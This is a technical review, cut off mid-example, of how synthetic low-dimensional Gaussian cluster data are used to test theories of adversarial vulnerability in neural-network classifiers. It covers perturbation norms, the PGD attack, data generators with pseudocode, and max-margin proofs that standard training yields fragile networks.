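# Synthetic low-dimensional cluster data as a test of adversarial robustness theory

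## Background on adversarial perturbations and the dimension of data

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, so it can be treated as a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to such a point, chosen to make the classifier give the wrong label. Neural networks are very susceptible to these changes, often even when a person cannot see them. Many researchers have looked for the reason in the geometry of the data: how many dimensions the space has, how few of them the data occupy, and how far apart the classes lie. Nobody knows the geometry of natural images exactly, so theorists often work with artificial data, in particular low-dimensional clusters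 of points in a much higher-dimensional space.

### The size of a perturbation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give an early and simple example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the test images. When they shifted each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the most damaging direction, it misclassified 99%. Despite more than a decade of work on defences, networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision, according to Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

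Let x be the input, y its true label, f the classifier and δ the perturbation. The attack succeeds if f(x + δ) differs from y and the size of δ is at most ε. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three definitions of success, in which f(x + δ) must differ from f(x), from the true label of x, or from the true label of x + δ. These nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the perturbation is too small to change the input's true label.

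The literature mostly measures perturbations by their l2 or l-infinity size. The l2 size is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity size is the largest change to any single coordinate. A perturbation that changes each of D coordinates by exactly ε has l-infinity size ε and l2 size ε√D, which is the largest l2 size possible for that l-infinity size. So a fixed l-infinity budget allows an l2 length that grows with the square root of D. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the rule for a general l_p norm as ε_p = ε_∞ D^(1/p). A common l-infinity budget is 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255. It allows an l2 length of up to about 1.7 at D = 3,072, and up to about 12.2 for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, where D = 150,528.

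An l-infinity perturbation of fixed size ε can change a model's output more as the input dimension D grows. Take a single linear unit with weight vector w and output w·x. The worst perturbation moves each coordinate by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, which changes the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that this sum grows in proportion to D if the average weight stays the same, so many imperceptible changes add up to a large one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the growth rate to √D, because networks usually start training with weights of typical size 1/√D.

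If a perturbation of fixed l2 length is spread evenly over all D coordinates, its l-infinity size is proportional to 1/√D. A network can therefore look more fragile in l-infinity terms as D rises even if its l2 fragility stays the same, so any claim that dimension causes vulnerability has to specify the norm. In the simulations in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024), the l-infinity attack size needed to defeat the network fell as D grew, and multiplying it by √D gave a trend similar to the l2 one.

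The best decision boundary also differs between the l2 and l-infinity norms. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, proved this for two classes on concentric spheres. The boundary that is safest against l-infinity attacks comes so close to the inner sphere that its l2 safety margin is smaller than the best possible l2 margin by a factor of order √D.

### Robust accuracy and the projected gradient attack

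Strictly, robust accuracy is the share of test points that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation up to a given size. Nobody can check every perturbation, and Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* that finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general. Researchers instead run an attack within that size limit and count the points still labeled correctly. Salvatore and colleagues note that this gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might cause more errors.

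The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made central to the field. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. It uses the loss L, the number that training tries to make small, which is high when the network is wrong. The attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the input so as to raise the loss:

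x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) )

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, α is the step length, and Π projects the point back to the nearest allowed one if a step takes it outside the budget. For an l2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient rather than its sign. The attacker repeats the step many times, often restarting from several random points within the budget. A single full-sized step gives the older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues.

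PGD can stop at a local maximum and miss a perturbation with higher loss elsewhere. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The evidence makes this conjecture reasonable but doesn't prove it.

The same work set out the standard defence, adversarial training, which chooses the weights that minimise the loss on the worst perturbation of each training input. Standard, or "clean", training uses the inputs as they are.

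### Intrinsic and ambient dimension

Most points in a 3,072-dimensional image space are noise, and the images a camera produces vary in far fewer ways than their number of coordinates would allow. According to the manifold hypothesis, nominally high-dimensional real-world data in general concentrate on or near a low-dimensional set (*How high is 'high'?*, 2025). A manifold is a smooth shape, the general form of a curve or a surface. In the usual definitions, given in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), a manifold's intrinsic dimension d is the number of free variables needed to describe position on it near any point, and the ambient dimension D is that of the surrounding space. The difference g = D − d is the dimension gap, which Khoury and Hadfield-Menell call the codimension. For the MNIST data set of handwritten digits, D is 784, and the estimates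 of d that Haldar and colleagues report range from about 13 to 38.

The smallest interesting case is a line of data points in a plane, with d = 1 and D = 2. Haldar and colleagues illustrate their argument with a drawing of this kind, to which we can add numbers. All the data lie on the horizontal axis, so the vertical coordinate x₂ is always zero. Points between −2 and −1 have the label −1, and points between 1 and 2 have the label +1. We can classify points by the sign of x₁ + b·x₂, where b is some number.

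Every value of b gives the right label on every data point, including new points from the same two segments, but b changes the angle of the boundary. With b = 0 the boundary is vertical, and the point (1, 0) has to move a full unit to cross it. With b = 10 the boundary lies almost flat along the data, and a vertical move of just over 0.1 is enough, though a horizontal move still has to cover the full unit. The data require the boundary to cross the line somewhere in the gap between the segments. Above and below the line the boundary is an extrapolation, and test accuracy does not measure how good that extrapolation is.

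The plane has one such free direction. A dimension gap of g gives g of them, and their effects combine. If each has the same coefficient b, the shortest perturbation at right angles to the data that reaches the boundary from (1, 0, …, 0) has l2 size 1/(b√g) and l-infinity size 1/(bg). For b = 0.1 and g = 100, the l2 size is 1, the same as for moving along the line. For g = 10,000, it is 0.1. This assumes that b stays fixed as g grows. If b shrinks like 1/√g, the l2 size stays constant and only the l-infinity size falls. The toy example does not show which case applies to a trained network, because that depends on how training changes weights that the labels do not constrain.

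A perturbation is on-manifold if it lies in the subspace that carries the signal, and off-manifold if it is orthogonal to that subspace. When the subspace is linear and known, any perturbation δ splits exactly into an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part. If the columns of a D-by-d matrix M form an orthonormal basis for the subspace, the on-manifold part is MMᵀδ and the off-manifold part is δ − MMᵀδ. Their squared lengths add up to that of δ. On average, a perturbation in a random direction has only d/D of its squared length on the manifold.

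Authors interpret on-manifold attacks differently. Haldar and colleagues call them "natural", reasoning that the learned boundary closely follows the true one within the data, so a perturbation that crosses the learned boundary tends to cross the true one and would mislead a person too. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) uses a stricter definition, under which an on-manifold adversarial example must keep its true label. The geometric definition used here does not require this, so whether an on-manifold perturbation exposes a mistake or changes the true class has to be checked case by case.

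### Networks and clusters

Most of the proofs concern a two-layer ReLU network, the simplest neural network that is not linear. It has one hidden layer of m units and computes

N(x) = Σ_j v_j · max(0, w_j·x + b_j), for j = 1, …, m.

Each unit sums the inputs with weights w_j, adds a constant b_j, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network sums these outputs with weights v_j, and the sign of the total is the predicted label, +1 or −1. A unit whose result is negative at x is inactive there, so small changes to x do not affect its output.

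The data come from a Gaussian mixture. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) uses k clusters, each with a mean μ_j and a label. To draw a point, one picks a cluster uniformly at random and adds Gaussian noise to its mean, with the same spread in every direction. The point takes the cluster's label, and many clusters can share one label. These data fill their space, so there is no dimension gap (D = d). Haldar and colleagues place similar clusters in a larger space.

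### Why theorists make their own data

The exact split into on-manifold and off-manifold parts requires the true manifold, which is unknown for real images. Haldar and colleagues concede that they cannot access the low-dimensional signal behind MNIST. Stutz and colleagues had to approximate the manifolds of their real data sets. For on-manifold attacks they used a generative network trained on each class, and some of the images it produced were visibly malformed letters. How close such attacks stay to the true manifold depends on how well the network approximates it.

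They therefore also built a dataset, FONTS, from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. Every image is a known function of a few parameters, so they could take an ordinary PGD adversarial example and find the nearest point on the true manifold. That point was almost always the original image, which means the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. When they restricted the search to the manifold, they still found adversarial examples, though with more difficulty.

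Gilmer and colleagues used two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, as the two classes. They knew the exact density of the data, could draw as many points as they liked, could design a network that separates the classes perfectly, and could make the problem harder by raising the dimension. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. Using an attack confined to the spheres, they still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Each sphere's surface has 499 dimensions, only one fewer than the surrounding space, so the result is hard to reconcile with the view that adversarial examples come solely from directions in which the data do not vary.

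The other reason to use artificial data is to ensure that a robust classifier is possible. If points with opposite labels lie close together, no accurate classifier can be robust, so fragility is not evidence about how a classifier was trained. Frei and colleagues chose well-separated clusters for this reason. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof that when classes are separated, some classifier is both accurate and robust. Suppose that points of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and that a classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. A point of class A is at distance zero from A and at least 2r from every other class. Moving it by less than r leaves it less than r from A and more than r from the rest, so its label doesn't change. This classifier is therefore perfectly accurate and robust to every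 perturbation smaller than r.

Real images also seem to meet the condition. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Yang and colleagues found that the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart in l-infinity distance, while the usual attack size is 0.031. In the other three datasets they measured, images from different classes were also more than twice the usual attack size apart, after they excluded a few duplicate or very noisy images. They measured only the images in these finite datasets, so the classes themselves may be closer together.

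A rival family of theorems holds that adversarial examples are inevitable whatever the classifier, and it rests on the opposite assumption about the data. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate a result of Shafahi and colleagues for classes spread over a unit cube. If a classifier assigns a class less than half of the cube, then a random point of that class is either misclassified already or within l2 distance ε of an adversarial example, with probability at least

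1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest density the class reaches anywhere. For a class spread thinly over the cube, U is modest and the bound is strong. For a class packed into a tiny region U is enormous and the bound is empty. In their own measurements image classes became more tightly packed as resolution rose, and attacks became easier all the same. They leave open whether the data or the networks are responsible.

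Separated clusters remove part of that uncertainty, because a robust network for them can be written down. Frei and colleagues construct one with a hidden unit for each cluster, using weights 4μ_j/d, bias −2 and an output weight equal to the cluster's label. The cluster means have length √d and are nearly orthogonal. The input to a unit's activation function is therefore 4 − 2 = 2 at the centre of its own cluster, where the unit is active, and about −2 at the centre of any other, where it is inactive. Only one unit is active at a typical point, and changing the network's classification takes an l2 perturbation larger than √d/8. No classifier could improve on this by more than a constant factor, because the distance between clusters is a constant multiple of √d.

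When the clusters are tight, the training sample is also sufficient for robust classification. Frei and colleagues note that assigning each input the label of its nearest training point then also withstands perturbations of order √d. The classes do not overlap and weights for a robust network exist, so if a network trained on the same points is fooled by much smaller perturbations, its fragility comes from which of the many networks that fit the data the training procedure selects.

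## How the synthetic data are generated

Haldar and colleagues add a dimension gap to the cluster model of Frei and colleagues, which makes off-manifold perturbations possible. Their simulated data differ in several ways from the data in their theorems, and some of these differences affect what the simulation can confirm.

### The recipe

The simulation begins with k cluster means, μ_1 to μ_k. Each is a vector of d independent draws from the standard normal distribution, written N(0, I_d). To make a data point, one picks a cluster j uniformly at random and adds to its mean a noise vector ξ from N(0, I_d/d), so that each coordinate of the noise has variance 1/d. The sum μ_j + ξ is the signal, a list of d numbers. Multiplying it by the embedding matrix M, which has D rows and d columns, gives a list of D numbers. Then one adds the cluster shift ζ_j, a vector from N(0, τ²I_D) that is the same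 for every point of the cluster. The theory also allows for ambient noise ω, a fresh vector of length at most 1 for every point. The finished input is

x = M(μ_j + ξ) + ζ_j + ω,

and its label, +1 or −1, is that of cluster j.

The noise ξ spreads each cluster out in d dimensions; without it, a cluster would be a single point. The matrix M maps the clusters into a larger space, which creates the dimension gap. The shift ζ_j then moves each cluster to its own position, mostly in directions outside the range of M, and ω is random observation error.

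Haldar and colleagues generate 1,000 training points in this way. They do not state how many clusters they used or how they assigned labels to them, and they mention no ambient noise. They also released no code, so anyone who repeats the simulation has to make those choices themselves.

### Means and noise at d = 100

The squared length of a cluster mean is the sum of d squared standard normal draws, which averages d. At d = 100, a mean is therefore about 10 ± 0.7 long. The paper gives this length as Θ(d), meaning proportional to d, but that must be a misprint for Θ(√d), since the theory assumes means of length exactly √d. The inner product of two independent means is typically about √d = 10 in size, and the product of their lengths is about 100, so the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.1. The means are therefore nearly at right angles and lie about √(2d) ≈ 14 apart. Two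 points in the same cluster are about 1.4 apart, because each point's noise vector has a length of about 1.

Near-orthogonality keeps the clusters from interfering with one another. Suppose we add up all the means, each multiplied by its label, and classify a point by the sign of its inner product with the total. At the centre of cluster j, the cluster's own mean contributes 100 with the correct sign. Each of the other k − 1 means contributes about 10 with a random sign, so their sum is typically about 10√(k − 1) in size. For k = 10 that is 30, and the rule almost never fails. For k = 101 it is 100, and the rule mislabels about one cluster in six. Frei and colleagues prove that under their assumptions this linear rule is correct with high probability, so their problem does not need the nonlinear classifiers they study.

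Those assumptions limit the number of clusters. The version in Haldar and colleagues amounts to

k(p + Δ′ + 1) < (d − Δ′ + 1)/10,

where p is the largest absolute inner product between two different means and Δ′ is an allowance for the noise and the cluster shift. By its definition Δ′ exceeds 2(1 + √2)√d ln d, which is about 222 at d = 100. The right-hand side is then negative, so no number of clusters meets the condition. Even for two clusters with exactly orthogonal means, d would have to exceed two million. The allowance is a worst-case one: in the simulation, the inner product of a mean and a noise vector is typically about 1. Still, the simulation at d = 100 lies far outside the assumptions of the theorems. If it agrees with them, that is evidence that their conclusions hold more widely than the proofs show.

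A separate assumption limits the length of the noise vector ξ to √2 ln d, or 6.5 at d = 100, and the simulated noise easily meets it. The paper is wrong to also give N(0, I_d) as an example of noise that meets the limit when d is large, because vectors from that distribution have a length of about √d, which grows faster than ln d.

### The embedding matrix

In the theory, the columns of M are exactly orthonormal, so each has length 1 and any two are at right angles. Haldar and colleagues chose such a matrix because it is an isometry, which preserves lengths, distances and angles, so the embedding would not distort the signal. In the simulation, they instead draw the entries of M independently from N(0, 1/D). At D = 2,000, the columns then have lengths within a few per cent of 1, and the inner product of two columns is typically 1/√D ≈ 0.022 in size. They justify the substitution by noting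 that these inner products are small.

However, small inner products between pairs of columns do not make M an isometry. For a signal s with coordinates s_a, and with m_a for the columns of M,

|Ms|² = Σ_a s_a² |m_a|² + Σ_(a≠b) s_a s_b (m_a · m_b).

At d = 100 the second sum has 9,900 terms. For most signals the terms have mixed signs and nearly cancel, but for some signals most terms have the same sign and the total is sizeable. By a standard result of random matrix theory, the singular values of M (the factors by which it stretches or shrinks signals in different directions) spread over about 1 ± √(d/D), here 1 ± 0.22. So M lengthens some signals by about 22% and shortens others by as much.

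This hardly changes the distances between clusters, because the means are independent of M, and M changes the length of an independently chosen vector by only about 1/√(2D), or 1.6%. But an attacker searches for the most favourable direction and may find one that M distorts strongly. The distortion also shrinks as D grows. With d = 100, the spread is ±0.5 at D = 400 and ±0.1 at D = 10,000. In their main simulation, Haldar and colleagues raise D while holding d fixed, which changes both the dimension gap and the distortion. One could separate the two by replacing M with an orthonormal basis of the same subspace, computed by QR decomposition (a standard matrix factorisation).

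The split of a perturbation δ into on-manifold and off-manifold parts stays exact for the random M if one computes the on-manifold part as M(MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀδ instead of MMᵀδ.

An exact isometry can place the signal subspace at any orientation to the coordinate axes, and this orientation matters for l-infinity attacks. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) describe the orientation by the subspace's coherence, the largest diagonal entry of MMᵀ, where the columns of M are an orthonormal basis of the subspace. For a d-dimensional subspace of a D-dimensional space, coherence ranges from d/D, when all coordinates carry an equal share of the signal, to 1, when some coordinate axis lies inside the subspace. One of their data sets copies each of two signal values into t of 20 coordinates and divides by √t, which gives a coherence of 1/t. Changing one signal value by 1 then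 moves the data point by an l2 distance of 1 for every t, but the l-infinity distance falls from 1 at t = 1 to 0.32 at t = 10.

A random M spreads the signal over all D coordinates. Haldar and colleagues use the random M to explain why the l-infinity size of on-manifold attacks shrank towards zero in their simulation, although the bound in their theorem does not shrink.

### The cluster shift

Without the cluster shift and the ambient noise, all the data would lie in the d-dimensional image of M, and every input would be zero in the other g directions. Adding the shift alone keeps each cluster a flat d-dimensional patch, but the patches no longer lie in one d-dimensional subspace.

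The shift has a length of about τ√D. Haldar and colleagues simulate τ² = 1/D, which gives a length of about 1, and τ² = d/D, which gives a length of about √d. The on-manifold part of the shift has a length of about τ√d, and the off-manifold part about τ√g. At d = 100 and D = 2,000, these lengths are about 2.2 and 9.7 for the larger shift, and 0.22 and 0.97 for the smaller one.

According to the paper, the shift makes the distances between clusters only slightly more variable, by 2τ² plus the variance of the ambient noise. That is small for a single coordinate, but over D coordinates the shift adds 2Dτ² to the squared distance between two clusters. For the larger shift this is 2d = 200, as much as the means contribute, so the distance between clusters rises from about 14 to about 20. A shift this large also violates the theory's condition on the clusters at every d, because the allowance Δ′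 includes a term 13Dτ²/8, which is about 1.6d and makes d − Δ′ negative. The theory requires τ² to be a small fraction of d/D.

Most importantly, the off-manifold part of the shift carries information about the label. In the simulation, all points in a cluster have exactly the same off-manifold part, and each cluster has a different one. If k is no larger than g, these k random vectors are linearly independent, so some weight vector orthogonal to the signal subspace has an inner product with each of them equal to that cluster's label. A linear classifier with these weights labels every training and test point correctly while ignoring the signal. Ambient noise would barely hinder it, because Gaussian noise of length 1 moves a point by only about 0.022 along the line between two clusters, whereas even the smaller shift puts their off-manifold parts about 1.4 apart.

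So the data help determine the off-manifold weights, unlike in the earlier example of a line of data in a plane. Haldar and colleagues call the off-manifold part of a hidden unit's weights "volatile biases" because, ambient noise aside, it adds the same constant to the unit's input for every point in a cluster. Unlike an ordinary bias, which is the same for all inputs, this constant can be positive for clusters labeled +1 and negative for clusters labeled −1.

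The data as a whole span up to d + k directions, d from the signal subspace and one more for each cluster. With k = 10, the data use ten of the 1,900 directions in the dimension gap and leave the other 1,890 empty. An off-manifold perturbation along those ten directions can move a point towards the off-manifold position of a cluster with the other label.

Whether such a perturbation fools the network depends on what determines the true label. If the signal alone determines it, as Haldar and colleagues intend, the network has made a mistake. But if every photograph in one group had the same faint background pattern, and the pattern predicted the label, a network that relied on it would be using a real regularity in its training data. Off-manifold fragility in this model can therefore come from a learned feature as well as from extrapolation into directions without data.

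### Other generators

Setting D = d and leaving out the shift gives the clusters of Frei and colleagues, who allow the noise to have any standard deviation σ up to 1 in each coordinate. With σ = 1/√d, the clusters are as tight as in the simulation above. With σ = 1, a point is typically about as far from its cluster mean as that mean is from the origin. At d = 100, two points are then about 14 apart if they belong to the same cluster and about 20 apart if they don't. The noise level affects how many clusters, k, the theory allows. For σ = 1 and means placed at random on a sphere, k can be of order √d, up to logarithmic factors. For σ = 1/√d and exactly orthogonal means, k can be of order d.

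Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, keep the dimension gap but drop the clusters. Their inputs only have to lie in a d-dimensional linear subspace, and the number, arrangement and labels of the points are arbitrary. The recipe above is a special case if τ = 0 and there is no ambient noise. Since every input is zero in the other g directions, ordinary gradient descent leaves the weights there at their random starting values, and the proofs of Melamed and colleagues use this. They can assume that the signal occupies the first d coordinates and that the rest are zero, because they measure perturbations in l2, and rotation changes neither l2 distances nor the distribution of Gaussian starting weights. They test on small datasets: seven points on a line in a plane, 25 points on a plane in three-dimensional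 space, and random points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a space of 784 dimensions.

Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022) use a curved version in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*. They draw a latent signal z, which the learner never sees, from N(yμ, I_d), where y is the label, so the two classes have means μ and −μ. The input is x = φ(Wz), where W is a full-rank D-by-d matrix and φ is an increasing function applied to each coordinate, such as φ(t) = t + sign(t)t². The data lie in a linear subspace if φ is the identity, and generally lie on a curved surface otherwise.

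The two classes overlap heavily in the simulations. The mean μ has a length of about 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so even the best possible classifier mislabels roughly 16% of the points. A wrong label in this model may therefore be due only to the overlap, which cannot happen when the clusters are separated.

The scale of W also differs from that of M. In a worked example, Javanmard and Mehrabi give every row of W length 1 and make all its singular values equal. W then stretches every signal by √(D/d), which is 4.5 at d = 100 and D = 2,000. Distances between clusters therefore grow in proportion to √D, whereas with M they stay the same, so under W an attack of fixed l2 size becomes weaker relative to the data as D grows. Both kinds of scaling can occur with images. Adding a grey border to every image raises D without changing any distances, while copying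 every pixel into a two-by-two block raises D and doubles all l2 distances. Anyone claiming that a larger D makes classifiers more or less fragile therefore has to specify how the distances scale.

Bürgin and colleagues needed data of known intrinsic dimension for a different purpose, the study of linear mode connectivity. Two separately trained networks have this property if one can move in a straight line from the weights of one to the weights of the other without losing accuracy on the way. Their generator has five classes with one cluster each, and

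x = PQ_c(μ_c + ε).

The class centre μ_c has independent normal coordinates, whose standard deviation sets how far apart the classes lie. The noise ε has a different variance along each signal axis. Each class has its own Q_c, a rotation that may include a reflection. P is a D-by-d matrix, but they do not say that it is orthonormal. They generated 50,000 training points with D = 128 and d = 2, 8 or 32.

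Rotating the centres does not change their distribution, since a normal vector with equal variances has no preferred direction. The rotations do change the noise, so the clusters become ellipsoids that point in different directions. Unequal variances alone would not put such data beyond the theory, as Frei and colleagues note that their assumption of equal variances can be replaced with a milder one, under which no direction has much more variance than the average. Low intrinsic dimension is the greater obstacle. With d = 2, the five centres lie in a plane, where two of them are always within 72 degrees of each other as seen from the origin, so the centres cannot all be near-orthogonal.

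### Pseudocode and parameters

The steps below generate data like those in the simulation by Haldar and colleagues. Test points have to use the same M, means and shifts as the training points, since new ones would define a different classification problem.

```
choose d, D, k, n, τ and labels y_1, ..., y_k from {-1, +1}

M ← D-by-d matrix of independent draws from N(0, 1/D)
    (for an exact isometry: factorise M = QR and use Q as M)

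for j = 1, ..., k:
    μ_j ← d independent draws from N(0, 1)
    ζ_j ← D independent draws from N(0, τ²)

for i = 1, ..., n:
    j   ← random cluster from 1, ..., k
    ξ   ← d independent draws from N(0, 1/d)
    x_i ← M(μ_j + ξ) + ζ_j
          (for ambient noise: add D independent draws from N(0, 1/D))
    label of x_i ← y_j
```

| Quantity | In the theory | In the simulation | Typical size at d = 100, D = 2,000 |
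|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension gap g | D − d | D − d | 1,900 |
| Number of clusters k | limited by the near-orthogonality condition | not stated | free choice |
| Training points n | no fixed number | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cluster means μ_j | length exactly √d | N(0, I_d) | length 10, cosine 0.1, distance 14 |
| Noise ξ | length at most √2 ln d | N(0, I_d/d) | limit 6.5, simulated length 1 |
| Embedding matrix M | orthonormal columns | entries from N(0, 1/D) | singular values from 0.78 to 1.22 |
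| Shift variance τ² | small multiple of d/D | 1/D or d/D | 0.0005 or 0.05 |
| Cluster shift ζ_j | N(0, τ²I_D) | N(0, τ²I_D) | length 1 or 10 |
| Ambient noise ω | length at most 1 | none mentioned | 0 |

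## Proofs that standard training on separated clusters gives fragile networks

Many networks can fit the same separated clusters, so to prove that training gives a fragile one, we need to know which of them training produces. This is partly known for two-layer ReLU networks, because long training drives their weights towards solutions of a known set of equations. The proofs in this section use data that fill their space, so D = d.

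### What long training converges to

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied homogeneous networks, in which multiplying θ, the vector of all weights and biases, by a positive number α multiplies the output by α^L for some fixed L. The two-layer ReLU network is homogeneous with L = 2, because the output gains one factor of α from w_j and b_j and another from v_j. Rescaling θ by α never changes the sign of the output, so the predicted labels depend only on the direction of θ.

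The training method is gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. The loss is the average of exp(−y_i N(x_i)) over the n training points, or the similar logistic loss. Once the average exponential loss falls below 1/n, every training point has the right label, since a single error would contribute at least 1/n. From then on the loss tends to zero and the weights grow without limit. Lyu and Li proved that any direction the weights approach is that of a KKT point (short for Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) of the maximum-margin problem:

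minimise ½|θ|² subject to y_i N(x_i) ≥ 1 for i = 1, …, n.

The problem is to find the smallest weights that give every training point an output of at least 1 with the correct sign. Their proof did not settle whether the direction could keep drifting among several KKT points. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for gradient flow, according to *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (2025).

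A KKT point meets the first-order conditions that any solution of the problem has to meet. For a linear classifier these conditions guarantee the best solution, but for a network they don't, as *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) notes. A proof about trained networks therefore has to cover every KKT point. The main condition is

θ = Σ_i λ_i y_i ∇N(x_i),

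where the gradient is with respect to the weights, every λ_i is at least zero, and λ_i is zero unless y_i N(x_i) is exactly 1. The form is easy to recognise from training itself. The gradient of the exponential loss is a sum of the same terms with weights proportional to exp(−y_i N(x_i)), so as the outputs grow, the points with the smallest outputs dominate.

The derivative of N(x_i) with respect to w_j is v_j x_i if unit j is active at x_i and zero if it is inactive. Let s_ij be 1 in the first case, 0 in the second, and some number between 0 and 1 if the unit's input is exactly zero. Then

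w_j = v_j Σ_i λ_i y_i s_ij x_i and b_j = v_j Σ_i λ_i y_i s_ij.

Each unit's weights are a weighted sum of training inputs. The random starting weights have no lasting effect on the direction except through which KKT point training reaches. For any input x, the two formulas combine to

w_j·x + b_j = v_j Σ_i λ_i y_i s_ij (x_i·x + 1).

The network's response to a new point depends only on that point's inner products with the training points. Theorists can bound these inner products when the data are nearly orthogonal.

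### Near-orthogonal training points

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, used these equations to prove that training can produce a fragile network when a robust one exists. Their n training points all have length √d. If p is the largest absolute inner product between two of the points, the theorem requires

n ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)).

This condition allows about d/3 training points if they are exactly orthogonal, and √d up to a logarithmic factor if they lie at random on the sphere. When it holds, there is a single vector z such that subtracting y_i z from any training point x_i reverses the sign of every KKT network's output. The vector is a multiple of Σ_i y_i x_i, and its length is at most of order √(d/(c²n)), where c is the smaller class's share of the points. By contrast, a network with one unit per training point can withstand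 perturbations of order √d.

The theorem doesn't depend on the network's width or starting weights. The perturbation is the same, up to sign, for all the training points and for all networks trained on them. Researchers had already observed both properties in attacks on practical networks, and they call such perturbations universal and transferable.

The result is surprising because for a linear classifier, the largest margin also gives the largest distance to the boundary. Vardi and colleagues explain the difference with d orthogonal points and two networks that have one unit for each point. Unit i has weights 2x_i/d and bias −1 in the robust network, and weights x_i/d and no bias in the fragile one. Both networks output exactly 1 or −1 at every training point, but the fragile network has smaller weights, so it is the better solution to the maximum-margin problem. When the two layers of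 each network are balanced in size, which doesn't change what the network computes, the robust network's squared weight length is √(d + 4) times that of the fragile one, or about 10 times at d = 100. Almost all of this difference comes from the bias.

The bias also makes the network robust. It keeps each unit well below its activation threshold at the other units' training points, so a perturbation shorter than √d/2 can affect only one unit. At d = 10,000, the network withstands perturbations of length up to 50. Without the bias, every training point lies exactly on the activation boundary of all the other units. A perturbation of length 2√2 ≈ 2.8 can then reverse the output at any d by activating many of them slightly.

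Their experiments went beyond the theorem's limit on n. They drew points at random from the sphere, gave them random labels, and trained networks of 1,000 units on up to d^1.5 points, for d between 100 and 1,000. In every case, a single perturbation much shorter than √d changed the label of every point on the margin, defined as the points with outputs within 10% of the smallest. At least 92% of the training points were on the margin. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. The limit on n therefore seems to come from the proof technique. However, the largest training sets had more than 31,000 points, so the trained networks had far too few units to represent the robust network, which needs one unit per point.

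### From single points to clusters

The theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers only training points, and fewer of them than dimensions. Frei and colleagues removed both restrictions by requiring the cluster means, rather than the training points, to be nearly orthogonal. Their condition on the clusters is like that of Haldar and colleagues, but with a smaller allowance, for the noise alone:

k(p + Δ + 1) ≤ (d − Δ + 1)/10, with Δ = 4σ√d ln d.

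Again, p refers to the cluster means, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. The training set must have at least k ln²d points, and its size also has an upper limit that grows faster than any power of d. Without the upper limit, a large enough training set would include points near the centre of a cluster with the other label, which would amount to label noise.

Frei and colleagues first prove that, with high probability over the training set, every KKT network labels new points correctly except with a small probability ε. No learner could achieve this with many fewer training points, because it needs at least one example from each cluster. The factor ln²d makes it very likely that the training set includes every cluster, since the chance of missing a given one is at most (1 − 1/k)^n ≤ d^(−ln d). The network can have far more weights than training points without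 overfitting harmfully.

They then prove that the same networks are fragile. The vector z is now a multiple of the signed sum of means Σ_q y_q μ_q, and its length is at most of order √(d/(c²k)), where c is the smaller class's share of the clusters. Subtracting yz from a new point x with label y reverses the output with probability at least 1 − ε. The robust network described earlier, with one unit per cluster, withstands every perturbation of length up to √d/8 on almost all points. So if both classes keep a fixed share of the clusters, the ratio of this length to the length of z grows as √k. For example, with σ = 1 and about √d randomly placed clusters, z has length about d^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors.

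### A worked example with ten clusters

Let d = 100 and k = 10, with exactly orthogonal means of length 10, five of them labeled +1 and five −1. Suppose there is no noise, so that each cluster is a single point and the ten means are the training set. The linear rule described earlier, scaled by 1/d, is

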